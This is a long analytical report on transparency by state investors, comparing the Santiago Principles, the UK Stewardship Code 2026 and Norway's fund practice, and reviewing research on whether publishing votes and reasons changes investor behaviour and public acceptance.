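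Many state investors fall outside the principles. The definition of a sovereign wealth fund excludes pension funds for government employees, such as CalPERS, which invests for California's public workers. Norway's fund counts, despite having "pension" in its name, because it invests the state's own money and owes no pensions to particular people.

Funds should regularly review their own compliance, either through self-assessment or with the help of a third party, and report the results to their owners. They can choose whether to publish the review. The forum has supported its members' self-assessments since 2014.

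In its self-assessment, *GAPP Principle 21*, the Norwegian Government marks the principle on voting as "Implemented" and describes how Norges Bank publishes its votes. Norway could have claimed the same status with far less disclosure, so a reader who sees only the word "Implemented" cannot tell whether a fund published more than 100,000 votes last year or just a sentence.

### How the British stewardship code works

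Stewardship codes are meant mainly for people who have entrusted their money to an investor, such as pension scheme members. The OECD points out that the right to vote can be part of an investment's value, so savers should know whether their fund intends to use it. Some countries also require investors to say in what circumstances they will intervene at a company, how, and how they will judge whether it worked.

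Britain introduced its stewardship code in 2010. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator responsible for it, published the latest version, *The UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025), on 3 June 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must report to the FRC every year. Their governing body must approve the report, and a senior figure such as the chair must sign it. If the FRC accepts the report, the signatory must put it on its website.

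Many governance codes let an organisation depart from a principle if it publishes its reason, which is called "comply or explain". This suits organisations that differ a lot, because a good reason for an exception is often more informative than a claim of perfect compliance. But it works only if somebody reads the explanations and objects to bad ones.

The British code uses "apply and explain" instead. A signatory has to show how it applied each principle relevant to its work, not just declare that it has a policy. The code keeps some of the flexibility of comply or explain. The FRC encourages signatories to explain why they left out a principle that might apply to them, and as a rough guide does not expect them to report on activities involving less than 10% of their assets.

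On voting, the FRC expects a signatory that owns listed shares to do the following:

- link to its voting records
- state what proportion of its shares it voted in the past year
- give its reasons for some of its votes
- explain whether any vote was part of an escalation, meaning an increase in pressure on a company
- disclose any conflicts of interest that affected its voting.

The British code goes much further than the Santiago Principles. Reporting the proportion of shares voted is useful because NBIM's record of a meeting does not show how many shares it voted. But a signatory to the code can choose which votes to explain, and has an obvious reason to choose those that make it look thoughtful. NBIM has less choice because its rule is to explain every vote against a board. The code's signatories also do not have to disclose their votes before the meeting.

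Some signatories do not have to report their own votes. A small pension fund that leaves voting to outside managers would report on how it supervises them, perhaps with a few examples of their work. That is sensible for a fund with three employees, but a pensioner who wants to know how the fund's shares were voted may have to look in the managers' records.

The FRC also asks for examples of private engagement and of progress towards the engagement's goals. It wants balanced reports that acknowledge setbacks. Case studies should be as specific as possible but "need not compromise confidentiality", so a signatory can describe a difficult conversation without naming the company.

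The FRC judges the quality of the report and does not tell investors how to invest or vote. Its main sanction is to leave an applicant off the public list of signatories. It accepted 125 of the 189 applicants in the first round under the previous version of the code, according to Professional Pensions' *125 signatories accepted to new UK Stewardship Code*. Respondents to the FRC's latest consultation described signatory status as commercially sensitive, which suggests that an asset manager might lose clients if it lost that status. The risk is smaller for a public fund whose members cannot move their pensions elsewhere.

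Other rules give the code some legal force. CMS's *New UK Stewardship Code Published* explains that certain firms regulated by the Financial Conduct Authority must disclose whether they comply with the code. These firms still do not have to follow it.

### What Britain loosened in 2026

The 2026 version has fewer principles and shorter instructions. The FRC (2025) said early evidence suggested that signatories could shorten their reports by 20–30% while maintaining quality. They must now submit the description of their policies and governance only once every four years, and report annually on what they did.

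The FRC also merged three principles on engagement, collaboration with other investors and escalation into one. In its *Feedback statement* (2025), it acknowledged that some respondents feared this would make collaboration and escalation seem less important. It replied that both are tools for influencing companies, not ends in themselves, and that an investor may not need them in a given year.

The most heated argument was about the definition of stewardship. The FRC's 2020 code defined it as managing capital to create lasting value for clients and beneficiaries, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and ...". The new definition ends with "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". The FRC said some people had misread the old wording as requiring every signatory to demonstrate benefits to the environment and society as separate goals.

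IPE's *FRC defends changes to UK Stewardship Code definition* reported that signatories objected during the consultation to losing the reference to the environment and society. The FRC had proposed to say in the supporting text that good stewardship "may" lead to wider benefits. The proxy adviser Minerva Analytics argued that this weakened the idea that responsible investors have to consider risks to the whole system, according to *Definition Downgrade* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025), which Minerva published itself. Minerva was also defending its business, because it opposed the new code's separate rules for proxy advisers.

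The FRC partly conceded, replacing the disputed sentence with one saying that investors take account of long-term risks, "having regard to the economy, the environment and society, upon which beneficiaries' interests depend". The Chartered Governance Institute welcomed the change because it brings investors' duties into line with company directors' duties under British law.

The critics were right that the new wording requires less. An investor can have regard to the environment and still decide that something else matters more, whereas the old definition made environmental benefit part of the purpose of stewardship. The difference is probably smaller for a fund that invests on behalf of a whole population, because its beneficiaries also live in that society and suffer from its pollution. It could matter more for a local government pension scheme, whose members are a small part of the public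 affected by the companies it invests in.

The changes to reporting may have a larger practical effect on disclosure. Shorter reports could be an improvement, since readers learn nothing from extra boilerplate. The four-year interval is riskier because, if a fund changes its voting policy in the second year, the FRC only encourages it to send an update, according to the summary in the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026*. The public could then be comparing the fund's current votes with an old policy.

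The FRC also promised not to remove any existing signatory after its 2026 application, to give investors time to adapt. By July it had confirmed that 191 organisations met the new code's conditions, according to the FRC's *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code* (2026). Another 99 stayed on the list because of their last successful application under the old code. For existing signatories, a place on the 2026 list is therefore weaker evidence of a good report than it was when the FRC turned away a third of applicants.

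### Which state investors have signed

The code is open to state investors. The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code* named sovereign wealth funds and local government pension pools among the investors covered by the 2020 version. Public pension bodies are the easiest examples to find. NILGOSC, which runs the pension scheme for local government workers in Northern Ireland, submitted its first report under the new code in May 2026 and remained a signatory (NILGOSC, 2026). According to Urquhart's *FRC updates on UK Stewardship Code signatories*, earlier signatories included eight local government funds and the Pension Protection Fund, a public body that compensates members of failed company schemes.

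The ACCESS Pool, which invests for several English local authorities, was on the list in the FRC's *Latest signatories to UK Stewardship Code announced* (2025). It is not in its alphabetical place in the FRC's *UK Stewardship Code signatory list at 9/7/2026* (2026). An organisation can drop off the list because it failed the assessment, chose not to apply or ceased to exist, and readers cannot tell which from names alone.

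The code suits pension bodies because they have identifiable beneficiaries with a financial interest in the results. It is a poor fit for a ministry that holds shares in a strategically important company, because the ministry may have bought them to protect jobs or national security, and the taxpayers who paid for them are not its clients. For such direct stakes, the OECD's demand that states explain why they own each company is more useful than a stewardship report.

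### The standards and Norway's practice compared

The table compares the three standards with the GPFG's practice. It omits Norway's white paper on direct ownership because the paper is one country's version of the policy the OECD recommends.

| | OECD guidelines | Santiago Principles | UK Stewardship Code 2026 | GPFG's practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | States that own or control companies | Sovereign funds that endorse them | Investors and advisers that sign | Norges Bank, as manager of the fund |
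| Published policy | Yes, with regular review | General approach to voting | Yes, resubmitted every four years | Voting guidelines, position papers and expectations of companies |
| Individual votes | Not part of the guideline on voting | Optional | Link to voting records | All votes |
| Timing of votes | None set | None set | None set | Five days before the meeting where practicable |
| Reasons for votes | Not part of the guideline on voting | Optional | For some votes | For every vote against the board's recommendation |
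| Exclusions | Not covered | General grounds only | No specific requirement | Companies and reasons, but no new exclusions since November 2025 |
| Who checks | OECD committee, country by country | The fund or its owner | FRC | Ministry of Finance and parliament |

The GPFG publishes its votes sooner than any of the three standards requires, and its rule on giving reasons for them is stricter than the British code's. The code is stricter in requiring signatories to disclose the proportion of shares they voted and to submit their reports to a regulator that can reject them. Norway's parliament can criticise Norges Bank but does not grade the bank's explanations.

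The GPFG's lead is also fragile because it depends on Norway's own decisions. If NBIM went back to publishing its votes once a year, with reasons for only a few, it could still satisfy the Santiago Principles, and the records would probably still satisfy the FRC's expectations on voting. A minimum standard protects citizens from a fund that publishes nothing, but it gives them little protection if an unusually open fund cuts its disclosure to an average level.

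### Scoring funds on their openness

Researchers have tried to make funds easier to compare by scoring them. The economist Edwin Truman began a scoreboard while the funds were drawing up the Santiago Principles. His latest version covers 64 sovereign funds and 33 elements, grouped under structure, governance, transparency and accountability, and behaviour, according to Global SWF's *Call for Action*. Its advantage over self-assessment is that an outsider applies the same questions to every fund, including those that never joined the forum.

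Average scores rose between 2015 and 2019. The forum's members scored better than non-members, but the seven founding funds that had since left scored higher still. These differences are more likely to reflect which funds chose to join and leave than any effect of membership on openness. Funds that were already fairly open may have been more willing to join, and some of the most open may later have seen little reason to stay.

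The scoreboard mostly measures what funds have written down, which is its main weakness. A researcher can easily check whether a fund has published a policy on ethical investment, but it is much harder to find out whether the fund follows that policy when a profitable company breaches it. Global SWF, a commercial data firm, criticizes the Santiago Principles on related grounds, because funds that adhered to them still became involved in misconduct.

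In November 2025, Norway suspended Norges Bank's power to exclude companies from the fund for breaching its ethical criteria. The fund still published the criteria, so a researcher who checked only whether it did would have missed the change.

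## Does publishing votes and reasons change how investors and companies behave?

When NBIM announces before a meeting that it will vote against the board, some other shareholders do the same. The best study estimates that this adds about 2.8 percentage points to the opposing vote, which rarely changes a result but may lead some directors to lose their seats. Studies of broader disclosure rules have conflicting results. There is much less evidence on exclusions and stewardship codes.

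### What happens when NBIM announces its votes early

NBIM's influence is hard to measure because other shareholders often dislike the same proposals. If a board proposes an excessive bonus, NBIM will vote against it, but so would many shareholders who hadn't seen NBIM's published position. Simply comparing NBIM's votes with those of other shareholders would therefore overstate its influence.

*Leading by Example* (Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich, 2026), a European Corporate Governance Institute working paper that came out of NBIM's work with researchers in Lausanne, gets around this problem by using differences in voting deadlines. NBIM announces its votes five days before a meeting, but the deadline for large investors to vote electronically varies between companies, mainly because registrars and custodian banks take different amounts of time to process votes. At some meetings, other investors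 can still change their votes after seeing NBIM's, while at others the announcement comes after the deadline, too late to influence them.

The researchers compared these two groups of meetings before and after NBIM began announcing all its votes in 2021. If NBIM's votes only predicted opposition rather than causing it, opposition should have changed by about the same amount in both groups. They looked at 7,139 management proposals that NBIM opposed between 2019 and October 2022, and excluded NBIM's own shares from the count. Votes against management rose by about 2.8 percentage points more at meetings where other investors still had time to respond. Opposition was about 12 points higher when the proxy adviser ISS recommended a vote against, and 6.5 points higher when its rival Glass Lewis did, although those figures probably reflect some prediction as well as influence.

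NBIM seems to have more influence where other investors would find it harder to make up their own minds:

| Management proposals that NBIM opposed | Extra votes against from other shareholders, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 2.8 |
| At companies with high past dissent | 4.1 |
| At smaller companies | 4.3 |
| NBIM's reason concerned the board | 4.3 |
| NBIM's reason concerned pay | 6.8 |
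| NBIM's reason relied on judgement | 3.2 |
| NBIM's reason cited a numerical limit | No reliable effect |

These differences are only suggestive, because NBIM does not assign its reasons at random. But the last row makes sense, because a reason that quotes a numerical limit adds little to what investors could already find in NBIM's guidelines. Votes that NBIM's staff entered by hand also seemed to have much more influence than automated ones, although the statistical evidence was weak.

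NBIM's announced support for shareholder proposals raised other investors' support by almost five points, while its announced opposition had no reliable effect. This result is less secure because nearly all the American and Japanese proposals fell into the group where investors could still respond, so the researchers were mostly comparing American and Japanese proposals with Italian and Polish ones.

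The study has other limits. One of its three authors heads a team at NBIM, which also supplied much of the data. The researchers could not see which investors changed their votes. Hardly any of the meetings with early deadlines were in the United States, but excluding American companies gave a similar, though less precise, estimate for management proposals (2.3 to 2.6 points).

*The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) summarises a separate study of the American market by Mary Ellen Carter of Boston College and three colleagues. The study covered more than 174,000 proposals at over 2,200 companies between 2013 and 2024. Support for management fell further when NBIM announced its opposition in advance than when it had opposed proposals without an announcement. The effect was stronger when ISS and Glass Lewis disagreed, and weaker when NBIM's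 vote was easy to predict, as with its standing objection to one person being both chair and chief executive. The study compares years before and after 2021, so other changes in those years could explain part of the result, but the pattern closely matches the Lausanne study's.

Since 2019, a second state investor, South Korea's National Pension Service, has had to announce its votes in advance at companies where it holds at least 10% of the votes, or which make up at least 1% of its domestic share portfolio. Kim, Ra and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect of Pre-Meeting Vote Disclosures*, compared companies on either side of these thresholds. Advance publication made other institutions more likely to vote as the pension service did, mainly when it opposed management. The effect was stronger among investors likely to have conflicts of interest. The announcement may have given them a justification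 for opposing a company they did business with, or they may have been reluctant to contradict a powerful public body. The comparison is weak evidence about companies far above or below the thresholds.

Other investors have started to copy the practice of publishing votes in advance. Storebrand Asset Management, a Norwegian firm, began announcing its votes five days before shareholder meetings in early 2024, partly to influence other shareholders. It cited the Lausanne research, which at the time put the effect at 2.7 points. In 2026, Korea's pension service lowered its ownership threshold for advance publication from 10% to 5%, according to Solutions for Our Climate's *Status of the National Pension Service's Stewardship Activities*.

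### Directors and share prices

A few extra votes against a director seldom decide an election. In the 41,760 director elections that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied, average opposition was only 3.6%. But a director who wins with less support than usual may be quietly replaced later. Using the same scheduling accident, the researchers estimated that each additional percentage point of opposition raised a director's chance of leaving within two years by 2.1 percentage points, which would double the normal rate of 2.1%.

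That estimate looks too large. Aggarwal, Dahiya and Prabhala (2019), whom the Lausanne researchers cite, found that an extra point raised the chance of departure within a year by only 2–3% of its normal level. The Lausanne researchers reply that they measured departures over a longer period and studied directors for whom NBIM's signal was unusually informative. Those differences could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it, because the estimates differ more than thirtyfold. The Lausanne study is better evidence that opposition pushes some directors out than of how many leave because of it.

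Investors also seem to welcome NBIM's opposition in close contests. Chiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Dissent*, studied 703 proposals from 2021 to 2023 that later passed or failed by no more than five percentage points. In the three days around NBIM's announcement, share prices rose by 0.62% to 1.56% more than expected when NBIM opposed management's recommendation, but showed no reliable difference from expected prices when it agreed. The effect faded when the researchers included votes with wider margins or looked only at companies where NBIM held under 1%.

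The researchers chose their cases partly by how close the votes turned out to be. Nobody knew which votes would be close when NBIM made its announcements, and the announcements may have made some of them close.

In Korea, by contrast, Ko and Kim (2020), in *The Effect of Pension Fund Activism on the Stock Market*, found that share prices fell at 46 companies where the National Pension Service announced votes against management in 2019. Prices did not react significantly where the fund announced its votes but did not oppose anything. So publication alone did not seem to move prices, and investors may have read the fund's opposition as bad news about the company. Evidence from 46 companies in a single year is too limited to establish why Korean investors reacted so differently.

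### The American rule of 2003

In January 2003 the SEC required mutual funds, which pool the money of many savers, to disclose how they voted their shares from July that year. Many fund companies earned fees by running pension plans for the companies whose shares they held. Labour unions suspected that the funds voted with managers to win or keep this business, and expected publicity to stop them. The industry replied that few savers had ever asked about votes. Its trade association put the cost of disclosure at $900 million over 20 years, according to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Says Yes To Fund Proxy Disclosure*.

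The main before-and-after study did not support the unions' prediction. Cremers and Romano's *Institutional Investors and Proxy Voting on Compensation Plans* (2011) compared how mutual funds voted before and after the rule on similar proposals to pay executives in shares. It found no sign that the funds' support for management had fallen, and some evidence that it had risen. An earlier draft, *Institutional Investors and Proxy Voting* (2008), also found no fall across a wider range of subjects, using 853 pairs of proposals at 582 companies.

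This is weaker evidence against disclosure than it first appears. Funds' votes before the rule were secret, so the researchers had to infer them from how voting results varied with the proportion of each company that mutual funds owned. Managers may also have proposed only the pay plans they expected the funds to support, which would have hidden any new toughness. Cremers and Romano acknowledged this problem but pointed out that companies with more mutual fund shareholders were more likely to propose a pay plan after the rule, which is odd if managers expected the funds to become harder to please.

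*Business ties and proxy voting by mutual funds* (Davis and Kim, 2007) found that fund companies with more business ties supported management more often overall, but were no more likely to do so at a client than at another company. *Do Pension-Related Business Ties Influence Mutual Fund Proxy Voting?* (Ashraf, Jayaraman and Ryan, 2012) found much the same for shareholder proposals on executive pay. Perhaps the funds did their clients no favours, or perhaps publicity had made it too risky to treat clients differently, but votes cast after the disclosure rule cannot show which.

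*Ties that Bind*, a later study of votes from 2003 to 2011, did find favouritism. Funds were more likely to support management at the particular companies they did business with, though only on shareholder proposals, and the effect was stronger in close votes. If that is right, years of public voting records had not removed the conflict of interest.

International evidence is more favourable to disclosure. Because countries introduced voting disclosure rules at different times, *Every Vote Counts* (Li and Yoon, 2024) could compare those that had just adopted a rule with those that had not. According to its abstract, more shareholders voted after a rule took effect, and management proposals were more likely to fail or meet significant opposition.

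This design accounts for worldwide trends better than a single before-and-after comparison. But it measures the total vote at each company, so it cannot directly show that the funds covered by the rule changed their behaviour. A government that introduces a disclosure rule may also be tightening corporate governance in other ways. Mandatory disclosure probably increases opposition in some countries, though the American experience shows that it does not always do so.

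### Whether companies act on published reasons

A company that loses votes may not know why, so a published reason should make it easier to respond. Michaely, Rubio and Yi studied a large collection of reasons investors gave for their votes. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, the reasons focused on specific governance concerns and were associated with later changes in board membership. But investors had disclosed these reasons voluntarily, and the Rotman School of Management, where Yi worked on the research, acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

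Kim and Kim (2026), in *Voice Without Influence?*, tested more directly whether companies act on the reasons. They collected votes by 12 global investors, including NBIM and BlackRock, at Korean companies' annual meetings from 2020 to 2024. The sample contained 70,726 votes, and nine of the investors were pension funds, according to Altiorem's *Voice without influence?*

Companies appointed more women as directors after investors opposed them over the lack of women on their boards, but a 2020 law explains this better than the investors' reasons do. The law barred large companies from having single-sex boards, and the increase happened only at those companies and only in the years before the law took full effect.

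No such law covered greenhouse gas emissions. Companies with assets below 2 trillion won cut their emissions after investors cited climate risk, but larger ones did not. The researchers suggest that small companies hear less from global investors and so pay more attention when one gives its reasons. The reasons therefore had little effect on the large companies that produce most of the emissions. The result for small companies is only an association, as investors may have singled out companies that were already under pressure to change.

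### Separating an exclusion from its announcement

Some investors seem to follow Norway's exclusions. Fahlenbrach and colleagues mention, in a footnote, informal discussions with NBIM and anecdotal evidence that several other funds track its exclusion list and drop the same companies. This is plausible, since copying a list takes little work. But the evidence does not show how much money is invested according to the list, or whether those funds read the Council on Ethics' reasons or only the names.

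An exclusion could affect a company's share price through the fund's sale or through the announcement. Researchers could separate these effects for exclusions made under the old procedure, because the fund finished selling its shares before the public learned of the decision. A fall during the sale would mostly reflect the fund's trades, while a fall on the day of the announcement would reflect the published decision, including sales by investors who followed Norway's lead. Researchers would still have to allow for other news, especially in a case such as Caterpillar, where the company's conduct was already controversial.

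General research on sovereign wealth funds is little help here. According to a summary by Chiu and colleagues, it found that share prices rose on announcements of both investments and divestments by the funds. This finding does not separate sales made for ethical reasons from other sales, or show the effect of publishing those reasons.

It is equally hard to tell whether exclusion changes a company's conduct. Norges Bank has readmitted companies that changed, such as RWE, but RWE may have moved towards renewable energy for reasons unrelated to its exclusion. The closest study, *The Systemic Governance Influence of Expectation Documents* (Aguilera, Bermejo and colleagues, 2021), used NBIM's unexpected release of its expectations on corporate governance as a natural experiment. Companies moved towards the standards in the document. Another version of the paper, *The Systemic Governance Influence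 of Universal Owners*, reports that the fund also changed its investments to fit its new preferences, so companies may have responded to the document, to the fund's buying and selling, or to both.

### Stewardship codes and boilerplate

Britain's experience suggests that a stewardship code can produce a lot of uninformative text. The FRC rejected many of the first reports submitted under its 2020 code, and later said that signatories could make their reports much shorter without losing quality. This evidence is only about the quality of reports, though, and a fund that writes an uninformative report may still vote carefully.

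It is much harder to tell whether signing a code changes how an investor votes. Investors who already take voting seriously are more likely to sign, so simply comparing signatories with non-signatories would overstate the code's effect. Research on voting reasons points to the same problem. According to Kim and Kim's summary, Macciocchi, Michaely and colleagues (2026) found in *Transparency in Voting* that whether an investor discloses its reasons depends mostly on lasting institutional policy, shaped by its clients and norms.

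In Japan, Uchida and Yoshikawa (2025) found that investors' voluntary disclosure of voting records led to more opposition in director elections, particularly from domestic investors, according to AlphaGalileo's *Enhancing Shareholder Accountability*. This suggests that a rule without legal force can change votes if it makes individual votes public. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a code that mainly calls for an annual narrative.

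### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure could encourage investors to vote the same way at every company. Dasgupta and Zachariadis (2011) show this with a mathematical model in *Delegated Activism and Disclosure*. In one example, a fund runs pension plans for some of the companies it invests in, and shareholders at every company propose to limit managers' perks. If the public can't see its votes, the fund can support the limit at most companies and oppose it at its clients. Once votes are public, that pattern would reveal that it favors its clients, so it votes the same way everywhere. If the limit is very valuable to shareholders, the fund supports it even at its clients. If the limit is only modestly valuable, disclosure makes the fund a weaker owner, because it sides with managers at every company to protect its fees.

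Nobody has observed funds making this switch, because their votes before the 2003 rule are unavailable. Davis and Kim's results fit the model, but *Ties that Bind* suggests that funds kept treating clients differently. The evidence is firmer for a simpler template, the recommendations of proxy advisers. In Li and Yoon's international study, the extra opposition was greatest on proposals that advisers had recommended voting against, so funds that had to publish their votes may have become more active mainly by following advice they had already bought.

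Matvos and Ostrovsky observed herding directly in over 3 million votes cast by 3,600 mutual funds between 2003 and 2005. Funds that withheld support from directors tended to do so together, according to Moore (2007), in *Mutual Funds’ Protect Themselves With Strategic Voting*. Those votes all came after the disclosure rule, so they cannot show that disclosure caused the herding. The NBIM and Korean studies are better evidence of cause, because in them a published vote changed what other investors did.

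Whether this is herding or learning depends on why investors changed their votes. If an investor reads NBIM's argument and agrees with it, advance publication has improved the vote. If it copies NBIM to save time, one mistake by NBIM can spread to many other portfolios. Reasons that rely on judgement have a larger effect, which fits both explanations because reading NBIM's argument and copying its vote are both most useful in those cases.

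The claim that publicity makes investors avoid contested positions rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Some investors clearly avoid announcing their votes early. BlackRock wrote in 2024 that it did not see influencing other investors' votes as its role, and staff at another large manager told Chiu and colleagues that American funds feared the SEC would treat early disclosure as "acting in concert". But a fund that keeps quiet before a meeting may still vote against the board. It is more suggestive that NBIM opposed boards less after it began publishing its votes promptly, but NBIM also wanted clearer priorities, so this single case does little to show that publicity caused the change.

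Investors might also respond to publication by moving difficult issues into private meetings that outsiders cannot check. Carter and her colleagues found that NBIM was more likely to meet a company when it voted against management, and that its vote had more influence on other shareholders if it had met the company first. This counts against the idea that NBIM uses private talks simply to avoid opposing companies publicly, but the study did not test whether publication changed what NBIM was willing to leave for those talks.

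### What carries over to state investors

*Optional Shareholder Voting* (2026) points out that research on shareholder voting has concentrated on registered investment funds. The lessons of the 2003 rule apply poorly to the GPFG. The rule was meant to expose funds that voted with managers to win pension business, but the GPFG does not sell pension plans to the companies it invests in. Its conflicts of interest are more likely to be political, such as a wish to avoid offending a foreign government. Publication might expose a vote cast for that reason, but we cannot learn from studies of mutual funds whether it would deter one.

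The studies of NBIM and Korea's pension service are more relevant because both are state investors. Even so, the two investors' influence depended on other shareholders having enough votes to change the result. If a ministry holds 60% of a company, announcing its vote early will not change the result. Investors also have to learn something new from the announcement. The American government has promised to support Intel's board in most votes, so investors can already predict those votes.

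Published votes are also more likely to persuade other investors if they respect the state investor's judgement. Chiu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sovereign wealth funds, because NBIM's transparency and governance structure are unusual. The opposite price reaction in Korea supports their caution. If investors suspect a fund of serving a minister, it could publish the same vote and reason as NBIM and persuade very few of them.

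These studies mostly measure how others respond to a state investor. Accountability depends at least as much on whether publication makes the investor itself vote more carefully or follow its stated policy. Researchers cannot use the 2021 change to test this, because NBIM had already published its votes after meetings for more than a decade.

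## Does openness make the public accept decisions it dislikes?

Openness sometimes makes the public accept decisions it dislikes, but less reliably than governments tend to assume. In experiments, people were often more willing to accept a decision-making process if they read the reasons for the decision. Letting them watch the whole process worked better only if the debate was respectful and rational, and openness could backfire when lives were at stake. Norway published unusually full reasons for its exclusions, but the dispute over the exclusions still reached parliament.

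The argument from openness to public legitimacy has four premises:

- People can see the decision.
- They read the reasons for it, or someone they trust does.
- The reasons seem fair to them.
- People who find the reasons fair accept the body's right to decide, even if they would have decided differently.

Openness can also lead to acceptance in less demanding ways. In *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box* (2014), her doctoral thesis in political science at the University of Gothenburg, Jenny de Fine Licht identifies four. Openness may lead officials to make better decisions, which people then trust more. People may also regard openness as fairer than secrecy, understand decisions better, or feel that officials are accountable. Some of these don't require anyone to read anything. For example, a citizen who dislikes secrecy may be content just to know that a fund publishes its votes.

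### Who sees the decision and who reads it

Anyone can look up online how NBIM voted, but people may not know this or think of the fund as open. In *Transparency actually* (2014), De Fine Licht ran an experiment with 1,099 participants to test how much actual openness matters. Participants who believed that a decision-making process was open considered it fairer and were more willing to accept the result. But their belief depended largely on cues, such as what outsiders said about the process, and much less on how open it was. Actual openness had no direct effect on whether people accepted the decision.

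If this holds for a state investor, a newspaper that calls the fund secretive could damage its public standing more than 100,000 published votes could repair. The experiment may exaggerate the effect of cues, because participants were judging an unfamiliar case and had little else to go on. Norwegians, by contrast, have had more than two decades to form an opinion of their fund, though few have done so by reading its records.

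The language of finance probably discourages readers too. In an undated campaign speech, Norsk Folkehjelp (Norwegian People's Aid), a humanitarian organisation, complained that words such as "portfolio" and "benchmark index" can make ordinary people think they don't understand enough to have an opinion. It argued that they do understand the main point, which is that Norway owns companies and some companies contribute to abuses. Research on regulators offers some support for this. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues report that people in earlier focus groups knew little about what regulators did but could form a reasoned view of what they should do.

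Most citizens depend on others to read the records. The broadcaster NRK did this for NBIM's votes at technology companies, and environmental groups have done it for climate resolutions. These readers are useful, but they look for problems. A Norwegian who never visits NBIM's website will mostly hear about its votes when somebody complains about them. Publication could therefore make the public less accepting of NBIM's decisions, even if nearly all the reasons for them are good.

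### Publishing reasons or opening the whole process

Researchers distinguish transparency in rationale, which covers the facts and arguments behind a decision, from transparency in process, which covers the discussions, negotiations and procedures that led to it. The Council on Ethics published long recommendations but not its members' discussions, so it offered a great deal of transparency in rationale but little in process.

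De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared giving reasons for a decision with opening the whole process, which they call "fishbowl transparency". In their experiments, participants read short scenarios in which a school adopted new rules of conduct. Some read the reasons for the rules, while others learned about the deliberations. Giving reasons made people more willing to accept the process, even when officials had decided behind closed doors and explained themselves only afterwards. Fishbowl transparency worked better than this only if participants saw something close to an ideal debate, with respectful and rational arguments. The journal version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy* (2014), calls the belief in a straightforward link between openness and legitimacy naïve.

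This result favours Norway's old procedure. Broadcasting the Council's meetings would probably have done little to increase acceptance, and might have reduced it if members had argued badly. But the experiments also offer little support for continuing to publish the Council's full analysis, because they show that giving reasons helps but not that longer explanations help more. If one page from Norges Bank satisfies the public as well as nine pages from the Council, a government interested only in acceptance doesn't need the longer version. The case for publishing the full analysis therefore depends on what critics can check with it.

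School rules are also a much easier subject than investments, because they affect people every day, while few Norwegians will ever notice the effects of selling shares in a Brazilian mining venture.

A later Dutch experiment came closer to the decisions of a state investor. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies* (2019), Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,546 adults about three regulators, which supervise financial markets, health care and schools. In each scenario, the regulator had to choose between punishing an organisation that had broken the rules and tolerating the breach for a time. Norges Bank faced a similar choice when deciding whether to exclude Rio Tinto or keep talking to it.

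The researchers divided the participants for each regulator into five groups. The control group read only general information about the agency. Another group learned what the agency had decided, and the remaining three learned more about how it had decided, why, or both. Information about the decision increased trust in the health and education inspectorates but had no significant effect on trust in the financial regulator. The education inspectorate was the only regulator for which giving reasons had a larger positive effect than other kinds of openness.

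Each of the 15 groups had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed small differences between kinds of openness. Three of its six authors worked for the regulators it examined, but this gave them no obvious reason to find an effect for two agencies and not the third.

The Dutch results mainly show that an effect found for one public body may not appear for another. They don't necessarily mean that giving reasons would fail for the GPFG, even though the fund is also in finance. Its most controversial reasons have been about bulldozers and rainforests, which an ordinary reader can follow more easily than a dispute over a lender's compliance. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues describe the results of earlier experiments as "mixed at best". One of those experiments found that information about procedure increased trust in local government, contrary to what the school study would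 suggest.

### When lives are at stake

In her thesis, De Fine Licht reported five scenario experiments that varied how much participants learned about a decision. Openness sometimes reduced acceptance, most notably for decisions about life and death. One paper in the thesis concerned priorities in health care, where funding one treatment can mean refusing another. In another, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), she argues more cautiously that openness is less effective when a decision involves trade-offs with human life or well-being.

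A likely explanation is that many people object to the trade-off itself. In psychology, a "taboo trade-off" is a choice between something people treat as beyond price, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. A hospital manager may have excellent reasons for refusing an expensive drug, but if the manager explains that it costs too much for the months of life it adds, some readers will be angry that anyone did the calculation.

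State investors make decisions of this kind. The Council on Ethics mostly avoided the problem because it based its recommendations on whether a company was contributing to serious violations, not on how much money the fund would lose by selling. If the fund begins to let economic considerations outweigh ethical ones, as the Gjedrem commission would sometimes allow, it could explain its decision honestly only by saying that a company was probably contributing to grave abuses and that it was keeping the shares because selling them would cost too much. That explanation would probably cause outrage.

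This gives the bank a reason, though a poor one, to keep such explanations private. If Norwegians would reject the trade-off once they understood it, secrecy would win their acceptance only by keeping them from understanding it. The experiments show that people can be expected to object, but not whether they would be right to.

### From a fair reason to a right to decide

The school study measured acceptance of a procedure, while the Dutch study measured trust, defined as whether people saw an agency as competent, well-intentioned and honest. Public legitimacy requires something slightly different. A Norwegian could think Norges Bank has all three qualities and still believe that parliament should decide which companies the fund owns.

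Openness could also raise average acceptance by pleasing people who already liked the decision, without reconciling its opponents, who matter most here. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues draw on research that found people examine arguments more critically when they dislike the conclusion. They expected clear reasons to overcome some of that resistance. But a determined opponent can also search published reasons for weak steps, and the Caterpillar recommendation contained several.

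De Fine Licht concluded from her experiment that governments will struggle to win acceptance through transparency reforms, because people judge political decisions largely on other grounds. One obvious ground is whether they like the result, and another, in the fund's case, is probably how much it earns.

### What Norwegians want from the fund

The best-known figure on Norwegian opinion comes from the polling firm Respons Analyse. According to a speech by Norsk Folkehjelp, 73% of Norwegians would rather the fund earned "litt mindre" (a little less) if this helped to avoid human rights violations. The speech doesn't give the survey's exact question, date or sample size. As the speech describes it, the question also encouraged people to say yes. Earning "a little" less sounds painless, and respondents had to assume that it would help to prevent violations, which the Graver committee had doubted.

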